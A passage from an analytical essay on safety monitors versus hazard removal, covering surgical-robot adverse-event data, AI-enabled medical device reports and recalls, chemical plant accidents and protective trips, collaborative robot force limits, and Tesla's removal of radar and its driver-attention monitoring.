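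Clinical studies of these robots don't settle which kind of pivot is safer. *First prospective comparison between Versius and DaVinci Xi for robotic radical prostatectomy* (Antonelli, Malandra and colleagues, 2025) found that Versius malfunctioned more often than da Vinci and operations took longer, but blood loss and complications were similar. The surgeons were experienced da Vinci users, so unfamiliarity with Versius may explain part of the difference. The pivot may not explain the rest, because Hugo also malfunctioned more often than da Vinci, and both have mechanical pivots. That result comes from *Intraoperative Performance of DaVinci Versus Hugo RAS During Radical Prostatectomy* (Antonelli, Veccia and colleagues, 2024), a study of 50 patients per robot. *Da Vinci® X™, Versius®, and Hugo™ RAS in minimally invasive robotic-assisted hysterectomy* (Garzon and Landi) found no difference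 in malfunctions among the three robots.

All these studies compare whole robots, which differ in much more than their pivots. They are also too small to measure rare injuries. If 50 operations pass without a torn incision, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. There is a sound engineering argument that the linkage prevents one kind of injury even when the electronics fail. But no one knows how many injuries it prevents, or whether arm collisions or poor positioning cancel out part of the gain.

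### Fourteen years of reports

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, including Nancy Leveson, 2016) is the largest of these record studies. The researchers wrote a program to search MAUDE, the FDA's public database of problems with medical devices, and checked its results by hand. For 2000 to 2013, they found 10,624 reports about surgical robots, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. The other 1,028 reports had no event type or were marked "other".

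The database includes deaths that the robot may not have caused. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports from before 2013. Half attributed the death to the ordinary risks of surgery and 7% to a mistake by staff, while almost a third gave little or no explanation. Malfunctions contributed to the injury in 62% of the 410 injury reports from the same period. That percentage is probably too high for robotic surgery as a whole, because people are less likely to report a surgeon's mistake than a malfunction to a database about devices.

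The table shows the main types of malfunction. "Converted" means the surgeon finished the operation without the robot, by ordinary keyhole or open surgery. Some reports appear in more than one row.

| Problem | Reports | Injuries and deaths | Converted | Postponed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 120 | 38 | 5 |
| Damaged tip covers or electrical arcing | 1,111 | 193 | 18 | 0 |
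| Instruments operated in unintended ways | 1,078 | 54 | 93 | 21 |
| System errors | 536 | 24 | 330 | 133 |
| Loss of video or poor images | 275 | 18 | 145 | 94 |

Damaged covers and arcing caused the most injuries, such as burns to tissue near the instrument. Staff restarted the robot in only 2 of those 1,111 cases, which suggests that its own fault detection was rarely triggered. A tougher cover would reduce this hazard at its source. Broken pieces are a similar problem, and in almost all those cases the team had to interrupt the operation to find and remove them.

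The third row includes instruments that moved without a command, switched themselves on or off, or didn't work at all. Two of these reports involved deaths. At the time, da Vinci was the only robot the FDA had approved for a wide range of keyhole operations, so most of the reports presumably concern robots with a mechanical pivot, and the database can't show whether software pivots are more dangerous. A mechanical pivot protects the incision, but the tip of the instrument can still move the wrong way inside the patient.

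### When the robot stops itself

The robot's own monitors trigger a system error and stop the robot when they detect a fault it can't correct by itself. Staff can restart the robot and carry on after a recoverable error, but after a non-recoverable one they have to finish without the robot or postpone the operation.

An interrupted operation was described in 1,104 reports. Teams restarted the robot in 334 cases, converted in 780 and postponed in 270, sometimes doing more than one of these. System errors and video problems made up 7.4% of all reports but accounted for 59% of the conversions and 82% of the postponements.

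The small number of injuries in the system-error row does not prove that the stops work, because the database can't separate useful stops from false alarms. If one monitor stops a robot that was about to cut an artery and another stops a robot because of a harmless electrical glitch, both reports describe an interrupted operation and an unharmed patient. The database also contains no count of the injuries that the stops prevented, and it omits dangerous faults that the monitors failed to detect, unless someone noticed and reported them.

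One heart or lung operation shows how a robot's stopping can lead to injury. An electronic part failed, and the robot reported a non-recoverable error. The surgeon chose to operate the camera by hand instead of converting to ordinary surgery. The operation became very long, the patient lost the carbon dioxide that keeps the working space open, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues also point to poor training and troubleshooting. The monitor had detected the fault, but the team had no fallback that worked well.

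A surgeon who converts an operation removes the robot partway through, with the patient already under anaesthetic. Finding the fault earlier is much less disruptive. The 1,019 malfunctions that staff discovered before operations began led to only 20 postponements and 2 conversions. For the hospital pump, the equivalent would be to test the sensor and the fallback before the patient starts to depend on the drug.

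Alemzadeh and colleagues recommend more safeguards, including barriers that keep instruments out of certain parts of the body and software that monitors the surgeon, the patient and the robot together. Their data show why better protection is worth trying, but don't test any of these ideas. The researchers say the database can't be used to compare complication rates in robotic and ordinary surgery, so it can't show whether hospitals would do better without robots.

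### What the number of reports can show

The yearly number of reports grew about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, partly because surgeons were using robots ten times as often. In 2012 the manufacturer also changed how it reported broken instruments, and warnings from the FDA and the press in early 2013 probably prompted more people to report. But the rate of injuries and deaths stayed fairly steady from 2007 onwards, at about 83 per 100,000 operations.

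Even that rate is a lower limit. Reported malfunctions were 0.46% of operations, whereas hospitals that published their own records found an average of 3%. The gap is larger for conversions. The 780 in the database are about 0.045% of operations, but the hospitals' studies found that equipment failure led to conversion in 0.9% of operations on average, 20 times the database rate. Some of those hospitals may have had older robots or less practice. Still, anyone who relied on the database would probably greatly underestimate how much safety stops disrupt surgery.

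Comparisons within the database need care too. Reported deaths were 52 per 100,000 operations in heart, chest, head and neck surgery, about nine times the rate of 6 per 100,000 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. The robots were similar, but the first group of operations is more complex, and surgeons had less experience doing them with a robot. In an earlier study summarised by Alemzadeh and colleagues, Lucas and co-authors found that malfunctions and conversions to open surgery fell with newer robots and more experience, while the number of injuries didn't change and deaths increased.

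### A navigation system before and after AI

In a more recent case, a manufacturer added a learned component to a device already in use. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its manufacturer, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that TruDi would use machine learning. According to the company, the new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

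*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) presents findings by Reuters journalists who examined reports to the FDA about TruDi. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the device's first three years or so on the market, before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. At least ten people were reported injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. In two others, a major artery was damaged and the patient had a stroke.

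Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any injury. Reuters couldn't verify the claims, and both cases were ongoing when it published its investigation in February 2026.

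The change in the number of reports looks dramatic, but it depends on three quantities:

reports per year = operations per year × problems per operation × share of problems reported

Reports about TruDi rose about ninefold, from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (a hundred in roughly four years). This could happen if TruDi became nine times as dangerous while its use and reporting habits stayed the same. It could also happen with no change in safety if surgeons used TruDi three times as often and reported three times as large a share of the problems. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without the number of operations. The FDA also warns that its reports often lack detail and that several can describe one incident.

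Knowing the number of operations would still not be enough to blame the AI. Surgeons may have started using TruDi for harder cases, or other parts of the software may have changed. According to the lawsuits, the two operations that led to strokes had the same surgeon as well as the same device. A wrong instrument position might come from the tracking equipment, which a navigation system needs with or without machine learning. To find the cause, investigators would need logs of what the software calculated and displayed. A comparison of similar operations with the learned functions switched on and off would be even better.

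That comparison would also test removal directly, because an earlier version of TruDi without the learned software already exists. Going back to it would be fairly easy if the new functions proved harmful. But the benefit lost by doing so is also unknown. The company designed the software to simplify planning and give feedback during surgery, and injury reports can't measure how much that helped.

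Keeping the software and relying on the surgeon to catch its mistakes is risky because surgeons use navigation screens when some of the anatomy is hard to see. If the screen shows the instrument in a safe place, the surgeon may have little else to check it against. In one of the stroke cases, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". A monitor would need an independent source of information, such as a second way of measuring the instrument's position.

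### Reports and recalls of other AI-enabled devices

Reuters also found that between 2021 and October 2025, the FDA received at least 1,401 reports about products on its list of devices that use AI. Only 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The rest can't be assumed to result from AI, since these devices also have cables, batteries and screens. But 115 may be too low, because a doctor who sees only a wrong result may not know that an algorithm produced it.

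Some of the reports concern Medtronic's LINQ devices, which are implanted under the skin to detect abnormal heart rhythms and use AI to reduce false alarms. The company says its AI has greatly reduced false alerts while keeping the true ones, but warns that the software can misclassify real abnormalities. At least 16 reports include claims that the devices failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one event and that no patient was harmed. Removing the AI filter might prevent a few misses but cause many more false alarms. The reports alone aren't enough to determine which would be worse for patients.

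Recalls offer another measure. According to Tuoi Tre News, a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025 linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which (about 78) came less than a year after the FDA had authorised the device. The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. The 60 devices would be about 4% of the 1,357 on the FDA's list in early 2026, but the list was probably shorter when the researchers made their count, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

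The letter reportedly put the 43% at about twice the figure for all devices authorised under similar rules. The figure may be higher because manufacturers release AI-enabled devices too early, but also because many of these devices are new. The number of authorised AI-enabled devices has doubled since 2022, and any recall of a device the FDA authorised ten months ago must have come in its first year. Early recalls would therefore make up a large share of the total even if AI made no difference. A fair comparison would follow AI-enabled and other devices for the same length of time.

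Recall figures don't measure injuries. The FDA counts corrections as well as withdrawals as recalls, so a manufacturer can fix a fault with a software update and leave the device in use. The 43% therefore includes recalls that remove a hazard, repair a component or add a safeguard.

The FDA doesn't require most manufacturers to test AI-enabled devices on patients before the devices reach hospitals. Manufacturers can instead point to similar devices that the agency has already authorised, including ones without AI. A hospital may then have no trial showing how much the learned component helps, and so no estimate of what its patients would lose if the manufacturer removed it.

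## Chemical plants and factory robots

For decades, chemical companies have removed stocks of dangerous chemicals from some plants and kept them behind protective systems at others. Since 1999, a California county has required its refineries to consider removal. Factories face a similar choice when people work beside robots.

### The tank at Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at the Bhopal pesticide plant. The tank held methyl isocyanate, a very toxic liquid intermediate that boils at about 39°C. Union Carbide, the plant's majority owner, put the amount at about 41 tonnes. The water started a reaction that heated the contents until gas burst out, killing thousands of people.

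Four protective systems might have reduced the harm. Managers had shut down the refrigeration unit that should have kept the tank cold. Workers had disconnected the flare that should have burned escaping gas, because a pipe needed replacing. The scrubber, which neutralises gas with caustic soda, was far too small for the flow, and the water sprays couldn't reach the top of the stack. With two systems out of service and the others too small, multiplying assumed failure rates would not give a meaningful estimate of the risk. If each system failed independently on one demand in ten, for example, all four would fail together only once in 10,000 demands.

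Ellis notes in *Making Facilities Safer by Design* that similar plants around the world had the same tank design and protective systems. Their owners accepted a large stock of toxic material because they thought a release was unlikely enough.

The alternative was to use the chemical as fast as the plant made it. Suppose the plant made half a tonne an hour and operators needed 15 minutes to stop a leak. About 125 kg would escape, roughly 1/300 of what the tank held. The plant would lose some flexibility, because without a tank between making the chemical and using it, a breakdown in one step would soon stop the other, and the plant would have to restart more often.

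According to Ellis, Union Carbide decided after the accident to reduce and eliminate such storage at all its similar plants. But the plant at Institute, West Virginia, still stored the chemical in 2008 under a later owner, Bayer. That year, an explosion in another unit killed two workers and threw debris close to a tank of the chemical. Bayer gave up the chemical in 2011.

Bhopal is strong evidence against keeping a large stock of toxic chemicals that a plant doesn't need. It is weaker evidence about well-maintained safety systems, because so few of the plant's were working. It does show how far such systems can decay.

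### A county that made refineries consider removal

Contra Costa County, near San Francisco, had four oil refineries and a series of serious accidents in the 1990s. Sawyer (2010) told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Randall L. Sawyer* that about one accident a year had killed workers or had a major effect on the community. The county's Industrial Safety Ordinance, which took effect in January 1999, requires refineries and chemical plants to consider inherently safer designs for new processes and when they act on the results of a hazard review.

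Sawyer, who ran the county's hazardous materials programmes, reported in 2010 that no covered plant had had an accident of the gravest class since 1999. That class includes deaths, serious injuries and major damage. The county's longer list, Contra Costa Health's *Major Accidents at Chemical/Refinery Plants*, contains 72 accidents, some of them at plants outside the ordinance:

| Period | Accidents listed | Deaths |
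|---|---|---|
| 1992–1998 | 9 | 2 |
| 1999–2004 | 31 | 5 |
| 2005–2010 | 17 | 0 |
| 2011–2016 | 8 | 0 |
| 2017–2022 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023–2025 | 4 | 0 |

The jump after 1998 probably occurred because the list became broader, not because the danger increased. The early entries are mostly fires, explosions and large toxic releases, whereas many later ones describe smoky flares or bad smells. Deaths are easier to compare. Four accidents killed people between 1992 and 2000, including a fire that killed four workers five weeks after the ordinance took effect. At that rate, there would have been about 11 more fatal accidents in the next 25 years, but the list shows none.

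Such a drop is very unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the ordinance may not have caused it. The county acted because of an unusually bad decade, so some improvement would probably have followed anyway. There is no comparison group of similar refineries elsewhere. Two of the four refineries have also stopped processing petroleum, according to Contra Costa Health's *CalARP Program 4 (for petroleum refineries)*.

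Even if the ordinance prevented deaths, its design rule may not have been the reason. The ordinance also required companies to look for the root causes of major accidents and study how staff make mistakes. County engineers audit each plant every three years, and Sawyer says a refinery audit can take five engineers four weeks. Contra Costa Health Services' *Industrial Safety Ordinance Annual Performance Review and Evaluation Report* (2022) describes the ordinance as one of four overlapping programmes with very similar requirements.

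The same review lists changes that companies counted as inherently safer design. The Phillips 66 refinery reported 14 in the year to June 2021. It replaced chemicals twice, took equipment out of service twice, and altered the layout or design of equipment five times. The other five changes were "changing equipment or adding alarms". The Martinez refinery's list included ten changes to procedures. A fall in accidents at these plants could therefore come from removal, better monitors or clearer instructions.

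Companies had also begun removing hazards before the ordinance. Sawyer reports that the county's plants held 46% less of the most toxic materials, excluding sulphuric acid, at the end of 1994 than at their peak in the previous few years. Serious accidents continued through the decade, though many were fires involving oil or hydrogen, which smaller stocks of toxic chemicals wouldn't prevent.

A duty to consider safer designs can also be easy to satisfy. In August 2012, a corroded pipe leaked at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, which is in the county but has its own version of the ordinance. Nineteen people narrowly escaped the vapour cloud before it ignited, and more than 15,000 later sought medical attention. Ellis says Chevron knew about this type of corrosion and the need for more resistant metal. Federal investigators found no documented, thorough analysis of the safer options.

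The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* describes the stricter rule those investigators asked the county to adopt. Companies would have to document their analysis of safer designs and use such designs "to the greatest extent feasible". Major repairs, new processes and accident investigations would all trigger an analysis. The county adopted amendments in 2014.

New Jersey also requires reviews of safer designs for processes that use certain hazardous substances (Santo, Rose and colleagues, 2023, *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*). A review doesn't itself remove anything. To measure the requirement's effect, researchers would need accident rates from before and after it began, both for New Jersey plants and for similar plants in a state without it.

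### A national rule that has never been tested

In 1996 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) declined to require such reviews nationwide, arguing that companies already made inherently safer changes as opportunities arose. The EPA adopted a requirement in 2017 and repealed it in 2019, before companies had to comply. A 2024 rule brought the requirement back, with a compliance date of 10 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

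The 2024 rule goes further than Contra Costa's original duty. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) explains that refineries and chemical manufacturers must evaluate safer technologies. Some must also adopt at least one practicable passive measure, such as a containment wall, or a combination of active measures and procedures that protects people about as well, so a company can still choose monitors.

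In February 2026 the EPA proposed dropping these duties for existing processes and requiring only an initial evaluation of new ones. In August, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the change as a proposal. According to the federal agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget, the whole package would save companies an estimated $235–242 million a year.

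Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* reports that the EPA supports its case with a 45% drop in reportable accidents, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. But SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) reports that accidental releases that injured or killed people have risen by nearly 50% in recent years. Both figures could be correct if they cover different years or different kinds of accident.

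Neither trend shows whether the safer-technology duty works, because no company has yet had to comply with it. The EPA also argues that it should remove burdens where no specific data show that they reduce accidents, but such data couldn't exist at national level for this duty. The fall to 81 suggests that accidents can decline without the duty, but it doesn't show whether they would have declined faster with it.

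### When a substitute moves the hazard

Water companies often disinfect drinking water with chlorine gas, which can poison people far from a leaking tank. Many could use bleach instead. Santo and colleagues warn that switching may only transfer the risk, because the bleach manufacturer also needs chlorine and may store more of it as the water companies store less.

Replacing one tonne of chlorine takes about eight tonnes of 12.5% bleach, so a waterworks that switches needs many more deliveries, though each load is much less dangerous. Bleach can also release chlorine if it mixes with acid. In 2007, staff at a power station in Contra Costa County accidentally unloaded about 300 gallons of a product containing phosphoric acid into a tank of bleach. The gas sent three employees to hospital.

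The substitution reduces harm only if it lowers the total risk to everyone exposed along the supply chain. If 50 waterworks in crowded suburbs give up chlorine and one remote factory stores more of it, the total risk probably falls. If the factory is next to a town and its chlorine arrives by rail, the water companies may have only moved the risk to people near the factory and the railway. Under a rule that assesses each site separately, both cases would count as successes.

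Removing a component can create a need for a new monitor. A pump without a shaft seal can't leak there, but Santo and colleagues note that it can overheat quickly if it runs dry. The plant may then need a device to detect that and stop the pump.

### Systems that shut the plant down

Ellis describes a typical choice between adding protection and strengthening the design. If a heated vessel gets too hot, the pressure inside can burst it. Engineers usually add a trip, which automatically cuts off the heat at a set temperature, and a valve that relieves the pressure. They could instead build the vessel strong enough for the highest pressure the heat can produce. The thicker walls cost more, perhaps too much for a large storage vessel, but they work without a sensor.

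The international standard IEC 61511 groups protective trips by how often they may fail when needed. The least strict level allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100. Each of the next two levels allows a tenth as many failures as the one before. These are design targets, and a plant meets them only if it tests and maintains the equipment.

Testing matters because a trip can fail without anyone noticing. If a hidden fault arises at a rate λ and staff test every T years, the fault will on average have been present for half the interval. So:

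chance of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

A trip that develops one hidden fault in 50 years and is tested every year fails on about 1% of demands. Testing it every two years doubles that to about 2%.

Adding sensors reduces misses but can increase false alarms. In the example below, each sensor causes a false trip once every 20 years, and a tenth of all faults affect every sensor at once. When a sensor gives a false signal, staff repair it within a few days.

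| Arrangement | Fails when needed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | One in 20 years |
| Two sensors, either can trip | About 1 in 900 | One in 10 years |
| Three sensors, two must agree | About 1 in 750 | One in 200 years |

Plants often use three sensors instead of two because three give nearly the same protection with far fewer false trips. In both arrangements, shared faults cause most of the remaining misses.

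A false trip also creates risk because the plant has to be restarted. During start-up, temperatures and flows change quickly, and operators do things they seldom practise. At least six of the 72 accidents on the Contra Costa list happened during a start-up or restart. In 2002, an interlock shut down a sulphur unit at Chevron's refinery, and the unit released sulphur dioxide while staff were restarting it. In 2023, a furnace tube burst during start-up at another refinery, and an operator suffered third-degree burns over 80% of the body. Contra Costa Health says that plates left in place on the furnace had restricted its air supply. That start-up may not have followed a trip, so the case shows only that starting up is dangerous.

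The list also includes failures of the protective equipment itself. In 2006 a shutdown interlock on a blower malfunctioned at a chemical plant, and four people at the neighbouring refinery were exposed to the escaping gas. In 2012 a relief valve at Shell's refinery failed open and released an estimated 7,700 pounds of hydrocarbons. Nobody was injured, but people in six communities smelled the release. The list can't show how often such equipment prevented an accident, because a successful shutdown rarely becomes a major accident.

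### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in 11 minutes

Many monitors only sound an alarm, and an operator has to decide what to do. On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, Wales, and the disturbance spread through the plant. A valve in one unit stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up behind it and eventually overfilled a drum on the line to the flare. About five hours after the storm, a pipe from the drum broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

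Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. The control system classed 87% of its alarms as high priority, so the ranking gave them little help. They missed the warning that the drum was too full. The refinery had also removed a safeguard earlier, when it modified the drum's emptying system so that pumping at full capacity no longer started automatically.

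Many of the 275 alarms may have been correct. Even if every sensor had worked correctly, the operators would still have been unable to find the few alarms that mattered, and testing monitors one at a time wouldn't reveal this problem. Later British industry guidance suggests no more than about ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major disturbance.

Removing some monitors can make the others more useful. Santo and colleagues recommend fewer alarms because operators can then learn the right response to each. This conflicts with the practice in Contra Costa of reporting added alarms as inherently safer design. But a plant can't safely delete alarms just because they sound often, since one of them may give the only warning of an overfilled drum. If a danger develops faster than people can respond, an automatic trip would be better than another alarm, provided the plant can stop and restart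 safely.

### Working beside robots

Factories traditionally keep people away from robots with fences and with gates that cut the power when opened. Researchers at NIOSH, the US occupational safety institute, counted 41 robot-related deaths in the country from 1992 to 2017, most of them caused by a robot striking a worker. The count doesn't include hours of exposure, so it can't show which type of protection works best.

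Some tasks need a person and a robot in the same space. One option is to limit the robot's force so that a collision does little harm. The other is to detect people and slow or stop the robot before it reaches them. The current international standard, ISO 10218 (2025), covers both and incorporates limits first published in 2016. Some of the force limits, in newtons (N), are:

| Part of the body | Person trapped | Brief impact |
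|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No allowance |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hand or finger | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thigh | 220 N | 440 N |

A force of 140 N is roughly the weight of 14 kg. Pressure has separate limits because a sharp edge can cut at a force that would be harmless from a padded surface. These limits come from a German study in which 100 volunteers reported when pressure began to hurt. They are meant to prevent significant pain, so they should leave some margin before serious injury.

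Tests at the German Aerospace Center also suggest that trapping a person is more dangerous than hitting them briefly. When a robot struck a dummy's head at up to 2 metres a second and the head could move away, the measurements indicated a low risk of serious head injury, even with a heavy robot. A heavy robot that pinned a person against something could break bones. These results apply to blunt surfaces, and a robot holding a knife can injure someone with much less force.

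Engineers can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a mass on a spring:

highest speed = F / √(μk)

F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the masses of the robot and the body part: μ = mM/(m + M). The standard's model gives the chest a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N per metre. For a robot with an effective moving mass of 15 kg, μ is then 10.9 kg and the highest permitted speed is about 0.54 metres a second. A hand that is free to move is much lighter, and the same calculation allows about 1.35 metres a second.

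Light arms and weak motors physically limit the force a robot can exert. Many robots sold for this work also measure the force on their joints and stop when they detect contact, so part of their protection is a monitor. If that monitor fails, the motor may keep pushing against a trapped person.

Detecting people before contact lets a robot move faster but requires more space. Suppose a robot moves at 2 metres a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.4 seconds to stop. In those 0.5 seconds, a person walking toward it at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres. The robot travels 0.2 metres before it brakes and about 0.4 metres while braking. The system therefore has to detect the person at least 1.4 metres away, plus a margin for outstretched arms and measurement errors.

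The loss in output depends on how often people come close. Suppose a task needs one second of movement at full speed and one second of gripping. At 0.54 metres a second, the movement takes 3.7 seconds, and output drops to about 43%. A sensing robot that stops completely whenever someone is near produces more than that if people are near less than 57% of the time.

But if the sensor misses someone, the robot may hit them at full speed. By the same formula, a chest impact at 2 metres a second produces about 1,040 N, nearly four times the limit. A factory can combine the methods by letting the robot run fast when nobody is near and slowing it to 0.54 metres a second when someone approaches. This recovers much of the lost output, but safety still depends entirely on the sensor whenever the robot runs fast.

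## Automated driving: fewer sensors, and monitors for the driver

A car that steers and brakes by itself depends on its sensors as much as a fast factory robot does, and it can't stop every time someone comes near. Most developers of self-driving cars combine several kinds of sensor. Cameras are good for recognising objects but work badly in fog or glare. Radar uses radio waves to measance distance and speed, even in fog or darkness, but gives only a coarse picture. Lidar uses laser pulses and gives a much more detailed picture. Tesla has instead removed sensors from the cars it sells.

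### Tesla removes radar and ultrasonic sensors

Tesla took radar out of its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021, and out of the Model S and Model X in 2022. In October 2022, it also began removing the short-range ultrasonic sensors that helped with parking and collision warnings (Electrek, 2022). Cameras and learned models replaced both types of sensor.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe. If radar or lidar disagrees with the cameras, the software has to choose between them, and Futurism quotes Musk as saying this ambiguity increases risk. Cost may be another motive. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* points out that cameras are cheaper than lidar, which matters to a company that hopes to build driverless taxis in large numbers.

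What happens when sensors disagree depends on the rule that engineers choose. Suppose cameras miss one obstacle in 100 and radar misses one in 10, independently of each other. Suppose also that in 10,000 miles the cameras would cause one needless braking and the radar four. These figures are invented:

| Rule | Missed obstacles | Needless braking per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Use cameras only | 1 in 100 | 1 |
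| Brake if either detects an obstacle | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| Brake only if both do | About 1 in 9 | Almost none |

Musk is right that a second sensor can add errors, which are false alarms under the second rule and misses under the third. But software can adjust to conditions instead of following a fixed rule, giving radar more weight in fog and cameras more weight on a clear day.

IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported the opposing argument in 2021, that a car with one kind of sensor has no backup when that kind fails. Tesla answers that its cameras overlap. When the company recalled cars to switch on software that detects a blocked side camera, its *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* argued that the other cameras would keep lane changes safe. That is reasonable for one dirty lens, but fog or low sun can affect several cameras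 at once, and adding more cameras won't fix that kind of common-cause failure.

### Phantom braking and poor visibility

Tesla says the Model 3 and Model Y kept or improved their safety ratings in the US and Europe after losing radar, and that their automatic braking for pedestrians got better, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*. But rating tests mostly take place in clear weather, and radar should help most in fog. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* relays a Washington Post report in which nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts described more crashes and near misses after the change. Their accounts don't include miles driven, so they can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

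The largest set of public data concerns "phantom braking", in which a car slows sharply for no visible reason. Complaints about it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began to rise in November 2021, a few months after the removal of radar. The agency had 354 complaints on file when it opened an inquiry in February 2022, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). If conflict between sensors was a major cause of false alarms, removing radar should have made them rarer.

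The closing notice, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists about 25,900 reports from 695,000 cars. Typically, a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph within three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA found no collisions. Some of Tesla's data correlated with the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

That doesn't prove the missing radar was to blame. Complaints also rose when the problem was in the news, and Tesla changed the braking software in February and March 2022. Incident reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, although Tesla hadn't put radar back in these models. The early camera software may have been the problem, or drivers may have stopped reporting incidents. NHTSA closed the inquiry because the hazard seemed low, but said it was not ruling out a defect.

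Most comparisons of Teslas with and without the sensors can't isolate the sensors' effect, because Tesla changed the software at the same time. When it removed the ultrasonic sensors, it also launched new vision software. Until May 2022 it also limited cars without radar to 75 mph while they steered themselves, so the early records reflect both the missing radar and the speed cap. Tesla also disabled radar in cars already on the road. It could have measured radar's effect properly by disabling it in a randomly chosen half of those cars first and comparing the two halves.

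Removing radar also created a need for a new monitor. Just Auto reports that, as part of the change, Tesla added a system to detect degraded camera vision. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether that system works in Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance package, which a driver must still supervise. Among about 2.4 million cars, NHTSA listed nine crashes, one of them fatal, and was examining six more.

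In the nine crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, the monitor either failed to detect common conditions that impair cameras or gave no warning until just before impact. In some, the software had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar might have detected those vehicles, but nobody has published a test that repeats the crashes with radar fitted, or a comparison with similar cars that have radar. NHTSA upgraded the inquiry in March 2026 and was still asking Tesla for data in July, according to its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

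### Waymo keeps every kind of sensor

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has also cut the number of sensors. Its fifth-generation system had 29 cameras, 5 lidars and 6 radars. The sixth, which it presented in August 2024, has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. The cars can still use radar and lidar when fog or glare affects the cameras.

Waymo's published safety record comes from the older vehicles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo's driverless miles up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo employees led the study. It covers too few miles to measure the effect on deaths, because at the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles,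 human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over 56.7 million miles.

Police records miss many minor crashes, which makes it hard to set a human benchmark. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used insurance claims instead. In 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, which often have automatic braking, it had 86% and 90% fewer.

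These studies compare Waymo's whole service with human drivers. Waymo also relies on detailed maps and limits where its cars can go, so the sensors may explain only part of its safety record. The results count against the strong form of Musk's argument, since disagreement between sensors evidently hasn't prevented a good record. They can't show that a car with only cameras would do worse, or that the sixth generation is as safe as the fifth.

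### Checking that the driver is watching

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the one ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The driver therefore monitors Autopilot, and Tesla added a second monitor that checks the driver's attention through the steering wheel and, in some cars, a cabin camera.

NHTSA examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use and set aside about half as irrelevant or impossible to assess. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes 211 of the rest as frontal collisions that an attentive driver had time to avoid or make less severe. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), also from NHTSA, gives timings for 109 of these. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel more than 150 metres. The drivers had met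 Tesla's requirements for attention, so the second monitor had failed to detect their inattention.

NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role. It couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate, partly because the automatic crash reports Tesla receives are mostly for crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record.

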